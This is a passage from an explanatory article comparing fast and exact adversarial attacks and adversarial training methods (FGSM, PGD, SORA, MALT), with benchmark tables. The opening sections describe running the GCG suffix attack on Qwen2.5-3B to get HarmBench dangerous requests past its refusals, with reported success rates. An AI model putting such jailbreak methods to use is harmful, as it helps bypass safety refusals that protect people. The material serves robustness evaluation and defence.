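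To estimate how vulnerable the model is, it is better to run a strong attack on a small sample than a weak attack on the whole list. In the 47 seconds exact FGSM takes to attack all 294 prompts, PGD-10 can attack 28. If it succeeds on 20 of them, the estimated success rate is 71%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, but it is much closer to PGD-10's 72.1% on all 294 prompts than FGSM's 24.5% is.

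Successes per second is the right measure when prompts are effectively unlimited and all successes are equally useful. In an hour, predicted FGSM would produce about 30,600 successes on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with roughly 1,600 for exact PGD-10. But predicted FGSM would need 264,000 prompts, and HarmBench's test set has 320. Its successes would also come mostly from the prompts on which the model is easiest to attack, which may matter if a developer wants to train on them.

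When each input matters, the right measure is coverage, the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds. A developer who wants to know which of 300 dangerous requests can get past a model's refusals gains little from quickly finding only the easiest 34.

A faster attack can succeed about as often as a slower one. In Ciosek and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the token-swapping attack GCG succeeded on 50.9% of HarmBench prompts with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones. At the published rates, the 320 prompts would take about 15 minutes with predicted gradients instead of 33. Random suffixes succeeded on only 5.9%, so the predicted gradients helped the attack succeed.

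Fitting the GCG predictor reduces the time saved, however. It required 80 exact attacks, or about 8 minutes at the same rates, and thousands of further gradients whose computing time Ciosek and colleagues don't report. Those gradients could use up much of the remaining 10-minute saving on a single run through the list.

### Adversarial training

A weak attack is good enough for adversarial training if the trained model also resists stronger ones.

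An attack without backpropagation could save a lot of computation compared with PGD, but little compared with FGSM. FGSM training takes about as much computation per batch as five forward passes, two for the attack and three for the weight update. PGD-10 training takes about 23. Removing the backward pass from the FGSM attack would save a fifth of FGSM training's computation, and an attack that took no computation would save two fifths.

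Predicted gradients are also hard to use in adversarial training, because the predictor may go out of date as the model's weights change. Ciosek and colleagues name adversarial training as an application but report no training experiments.

The main danger of one-step training is catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, and often within one, the model's accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Teymourian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and got 85.2% accuracy on clean images, 86.0% under FGSM and 0.06% under PGD-10.

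They attribute the collapse partly to the fixed step length. If the attack always moves an image by the same amount, the model can learn to classify correctly at that distance without becoming robust at shorter ones. One of their FGSM-trained models scored 91.3% under FGSM with ε = 5/255 but 38.2% with ε = 3/255. A larger perturbation should reduce accuracy more, so this model also fails Carlini and colleagues' check on perturbation budgets.

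A random start helps because it varies where the steps land, but it isn't reliable. In Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, RS-FGSM training gave 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on a PreActResNet-18 but 0% on a WideResNet-28. N-FGSM, which uses a wider range of random noise and doesn't clip the perturbation back into the budget, reached 44.0% and 45.3% on the same two networks.

Gradient alignment, or GradAlign, is a remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point have different directions:

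penalty = 1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

Keeping the gradients aligned makes the loss nearly linear within the budget, so a single step comes close to the best perturbation. But training has to differentiate the gradients, which takes a lot of computation. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds, compared with 1,996 for FGSM training and 6,954 for PGD training, so it lost most of the time FGSM saves over PGD.

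### Choosing the step length with SORA

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues introduced, adjusts the step length to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it. The slope along the sign direction is ‖g‖₁ at the start and sign(g) · g′ at the end, so the fraction of the slope that remains is

r = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

If r is 1, the slope hasn't changed and a longer step would raise the loss further. If r is 0.5 after a step of length α, the slope has halved. On a quadratic loss it would reach zero at 2α, where the loss is highest. The general formula for the best length is α/(1 − r). SORA replaces α with a constant, uses a running average of r, and limits the step to twice the budget:

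α* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − r))

When r is 1 or more, SORA uses 2ε. With ε = 8/255, an average r of 0.5 gives a step of 0.04, or about 10/255, and any value above about 0.68 gives the maximum of 16/255. SORA then draws a separate random step between zero and α* for each colour value, so the perturbations don't all have the same size.

Calculating r takes almost no extra computation because the backward pass for the weight update also provides g′, as in "free" adversarial training. SORA applies the new step length to the next batch, on the assumption that the loss has similar curvature there.

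The table shows results for a PreActResNet-18 with ε = 8/255.

| Training attack | Forward and backward passes per batch | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 + 2 | 83.8% | 0.0% | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| RS-FGSM | 2 + 2 | 82.6% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 1.0% |
| GradAlign | 3 + 2 | 82.4% | 42.5% | 45.7% | 0.8% |
| N-FGSM | 2 + 2 | 79.1% | 44.0% | 74.9% | 1.9% |
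| SORA | 2 + 2 | 79.9% | 43.8% | 84.9% | 35.5% |
| PGD-2 | 3 + 3 | 83.8% | 42.3% | 83.5% | 40.8% |
| PGD-10 | 11 + 11 | 79.4% | 46.2% | 77.6% | 50.7% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA does about as well as N-FGSM. It used the maximum step length for almost all of training, so its adjustments had little effect. On PathMNIST, it shortened the steps repeatedly and avoided the collapse seen in the other one-step methods in the table.

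On PathMNIST, two-step PGD training did 5 percentage points better than SORA with only 50% more passes, and PGD-10 did 15 points better. Teymourian and colleagues describe SORA as consistently matching or surpassing the best fast methods, but with a WideResNet-28 on Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.3%, compared with 16.6% for N-FGSM. SORA had higher clean accuracy in that test.

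The comparison also depends on settings, because each method used one configuration for every dataset. Halving N-FGSM's usual step length raised its accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST, not far below SORA's 43.6%, but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. A developer would therefore have to tune N-FGSM for each dataset, and five or six tuning runs take about as many passes as training once with PGD-10.

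Pan and Yao's results are more favourable to one-step training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each method.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

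LIET, a recent method that removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting, came within half a point of the best PGD result and took 37% as long to train. Both used about 1.4 GB of GPU memory. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 the one-step methods surpassed it only when PGD training didn't use weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the model's weights.

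FGSM training scored 37.3% in Pan and Yao's experiments but 0% in Teymourian and colleagues'. The difference is probably due to how Pan and Yao chose the final model. They kept the version with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on separate validation images, so if the model collapsed late in training, they would still have a version from before the collapse. Occasional tests with a stronger attack can therefore limit the damage from training with a weak one.

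### Getting more from exact gradients

An evaluator short of time can also keep exact gradients but compute fewer of them. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) does this by choosing better target classes. AutoAttack's targeted attacks target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, but a high-scoring class isn't always easy to reach.

For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary with another class is

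distance = score gap / length of the gradient of that gap

Suppose class B trails the correct class by 2 points and the gradient of that gap has length 1, while class C trails by 3 points and the gradient of its gap has length 3. Dividing each gap by the length of its gradient puts the boundary with B 2 units away and the boundary with C only 1 unit away, although B has the higher score. MALT calculates this distance for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, then runs APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, against the nearest nine.

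If every attack fails, MALT needs 1,900 forward and backward passes per image and AutoAttack needs 9,727. Nearly all the saving comes from leaving out two of AutoAttack's components, FAB (2,727 passes) and Square Attack (5,000 passes). MALT can omit them without missing vulnerable images because it chooses better targets.

Melamed and colleagues tested MALT and AutoAttack on nine defended models. MALT was about five times as fast on ImageNet (ε = 4/255) and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100 (ε = 8/255). It succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on a few more, so robust accuracy was up to 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT. The speedup was smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack succeeded early on more images there and could skip its remaining attacks on them.

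MALT's ranking is useful only when there are many classes. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, and AutoAttack already targets all of them. MALT also leaves out Square Attack, AutoAttack's only gradient-free component. That did no harm on these nine models, but MALT could badly overestimate the robustness of a defence like PixelDefend, whose gradients vanish.

Another way to save time is to attack fewer images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images, and ran Square Attack and two versions of APGD but not FAB. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. With 2,500 of the 10,000 test images, the margin of error from sampling is less than two percentage points in either direction, whereas a weak attack always overstates robustness, by an unknown amount.

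Researchers have also looked for faster substitutes for a full evaluation. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) cites the Minimum-Margin Attack, which is meant to give reliable estimates with much less computation. *Auto-ART* describes RDI, a score based on how well a model's internal features separate the classes, which takes about a thirtieth as long as PGD. That speed could help a developer compare models, but because RDI doesn't run an attack, it can't identify an input on which a model fails.
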